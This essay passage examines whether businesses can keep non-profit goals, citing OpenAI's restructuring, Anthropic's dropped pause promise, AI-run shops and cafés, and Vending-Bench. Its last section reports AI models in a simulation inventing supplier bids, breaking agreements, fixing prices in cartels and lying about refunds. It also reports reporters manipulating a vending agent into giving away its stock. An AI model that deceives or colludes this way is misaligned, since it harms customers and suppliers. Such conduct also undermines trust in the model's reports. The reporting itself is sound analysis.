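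A principal who wants to keep human staff may face rivals that have none. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI systems run businesses, thinks the danger to established firms comes from new companies with no people in them. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate that this is about two years away for a business like Walmart and five years away for health care. These are one founder's guesses, and he has an interest in the technology. If he is right, the cost of the principal's goal will rise every year as AI gets cheaper, and a return that was high enough when she adopted the goal may become too low.

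Relying on profit-seeking investors can leave her vulnerable even if her business is doing well. A baker who grows out of her own earnings has to satisfy only herself, but a company that needs far more money than it earns has to persuade investors who could put theirs elsewhere. They may refuse to fund a non-financial goal, whether the company pursues it through its spending or through the way it operates.

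### OpenAI's limit on investors' profits

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary to raise money. According to the online essay *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, the subsidiary's investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI had hinted that later investors would have lower limits. The essay welcomes the limit because it left open the possibility that very powerful AI would not make a few shareholders enormously rich, but complains that OpenAI had not said how it would distribute the money above the limit.

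This was a spending goal, since it determined who would receive the profit and not how OpenAI would earn it. Even a limit of 100 times can matter a lot to investors betting on a small chance of an enormous success. Suppose an investor thinks a company has 1 chance in 200 of repaying her 1,000 times over, 1 chance in 10 of repaying her five times over, and otherwise will repay nothing. Without a limit, she expects 5.5 for each unit she puts in. With a limit of 100 times, she expects 1, so she only breaks even on average. With a limit of 20 times, she expects 0.6 and would do better to keep her money.

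OpenAI gave a reason of this kind for changing its structure. In December 2024 it said that it needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares at that scale. SoftBank led a financing round of up to $40 billion in 2025, on terms that could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and law professors published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. The group argued that the nonprofit's control existed to put OpenAI's charitable purpose ahead of its investors' returns. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October it turned the company into a public benefit corporation,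 whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The conversion removed the limits on profit, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and held about 26 per cent of the shares.

OpenAI stayed in business and adapted by giving up the part of its goal that investors disliked most. SoftBank's terms are unusually direct evidence of pressure from profit-seeking capital, because keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. The case is weaker evidence that competition would have closed a company that kept the limit. OpenAI needed so much money because it had chosen to build some of the largest AI models in the world, and a laboratory building smaller ones might have managed without SoftBank. Employees with a stake in the company also stood to gain from the change, so the need for capital may not have been the only reason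 for it.

How much of the original goal survives will depend partly on what the nonprofit does with its shares. A quarter of a very large company could pay for more charitable work than the whole of a small one. But a minority stake brings the nonprofit only a minority of the profit, whereas under the old arrangement it would have received all profit above the investors' limits.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

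Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes with OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, once included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", published that month by the news site Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

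The promise to pause was an operating goal, and an expensive one because Anthropic's customers can switch to a better model within days. The new policy keeps the goal only while Anthropic has a form of market power, when it is far enough ahead of its rivals to pause for a while without losing its place. The policy drops the goal when rivals are close and a pause would cost the most.

The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". When rivals are close, the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise to stop, though that is when a company is most tempted to skip precautions and the promise matters most. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a pause does little good if a rival trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Both arguments could be right, and both support a rule that binds every developer.

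Anthropic also adapted, but while OpenAI had investors whose terms depended on the change, Anthropic altered its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. That makes the case less useful as a test of selection, because a company that wrongly believes it can't afford a goal will abandon it just as quickly as one that really can't. There are no figures for the customers or revenue Anthropic would have lost by pausing.

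### A shop with an AI manager

People made the decisions in both companies. The evidence on firms where an AI system makes the decisions comes mostly from very small-scale experiments.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

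The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that the system passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the system announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

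Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The shop therefore ran as if its goal were to please whoever was asking, though its principal had not chosen that goal. This tendency would cost money even for a principal who wants only profit. A principal who wants to keep her staff or deal honestly would bear that cost as well as the cost of her own goal, and she might struggle to tell the two apart.

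Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses became rare after the company switched the shop to newer models, displayed what each item had cost, and made the system check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. The shop also opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes and compared them to the institutional memory of a human firm. This is close to what Nelson and Winter meant by a routine.

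Anthropic's addition of a second AI system as chief executive, to set targets and restrain the shopkeeper's generosity, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that both systems ran on the same model and so had many of the same weaknesses. An owner who uses one AI system to check another may have the same problem.

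The shop adapted and improved, but not because of competition. Its owner covered the early losses and rebuilt it, and its only rival was a staff refrigerator that offered some of the same drinks free. A similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* came closest to being eliminated. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats an account in which reporters talked the system into giving away all its stock, and it then went bankrupt. The reporters were deliberately testing it, so its failure shows what a determined customer can do but not how ordinary competition would affect it.

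Reliable figures on profit are scarce. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 for seven machines, and notes that these are not profits. By June 2026, Petersson was saying he didn't think humans could run the office vending business much better, but Lichtenberg gives no financial accounts to support this.

### A store and a café that lose money

Andon Labs has also given AI systems larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000 to make the store profitable. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders want to learn what such systems can do and are not seeking retail profits.

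Reports of the store's losses conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance had fallen to $61,200, a loss of nearly $40,000. The figures may refer to different dates, or one report may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

Luna was kind to the staff. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store, and excused 27 late arrivals. Petersson blamed the losses partly on this leniency. But four months' rent comes to $30,000, and a shop that sells candles and greeting cards could have lost money under a strict manager too, so the cost of the kindness is unknown.

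The company's café in Stockholm, which runs on Google's model Gemini, has fared no better. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that went on setup, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

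Neither business has adapted or been eliminated so far. Both have stayed open on outside money, the exception Friedman allowed. The store's three-year rent is $270,000, well above the $100,000 that Luna received, so the founders had committed to losses that no ordinary shopkeeper would plan for. They could accept those losses because the store serves their product research whether or not it sells anything.

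### The price of honesty in a simulated market

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI models manage vending machines for a year. Requiring a model to deal honestly might have a measurable cost there. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. During the simulation, it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival systems and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

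An earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that three previous Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs gives a possible cause for the lower earnings other than honesty. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at much greater length, so it had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often and may have forgotten things that mattered.

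The cost of a rule in the growth formula can't be estimated from these results, because the models differ in skill as well as in conduct. A better test would run the same model twice in the same market, once with instructions to be honest and once without, and compare the returns. This would still leave out some of the cost of lying, because a real supplier who discovers a false bid can refuse to deal again or go to court, and a simulation includes such losses only if its designers build them in.
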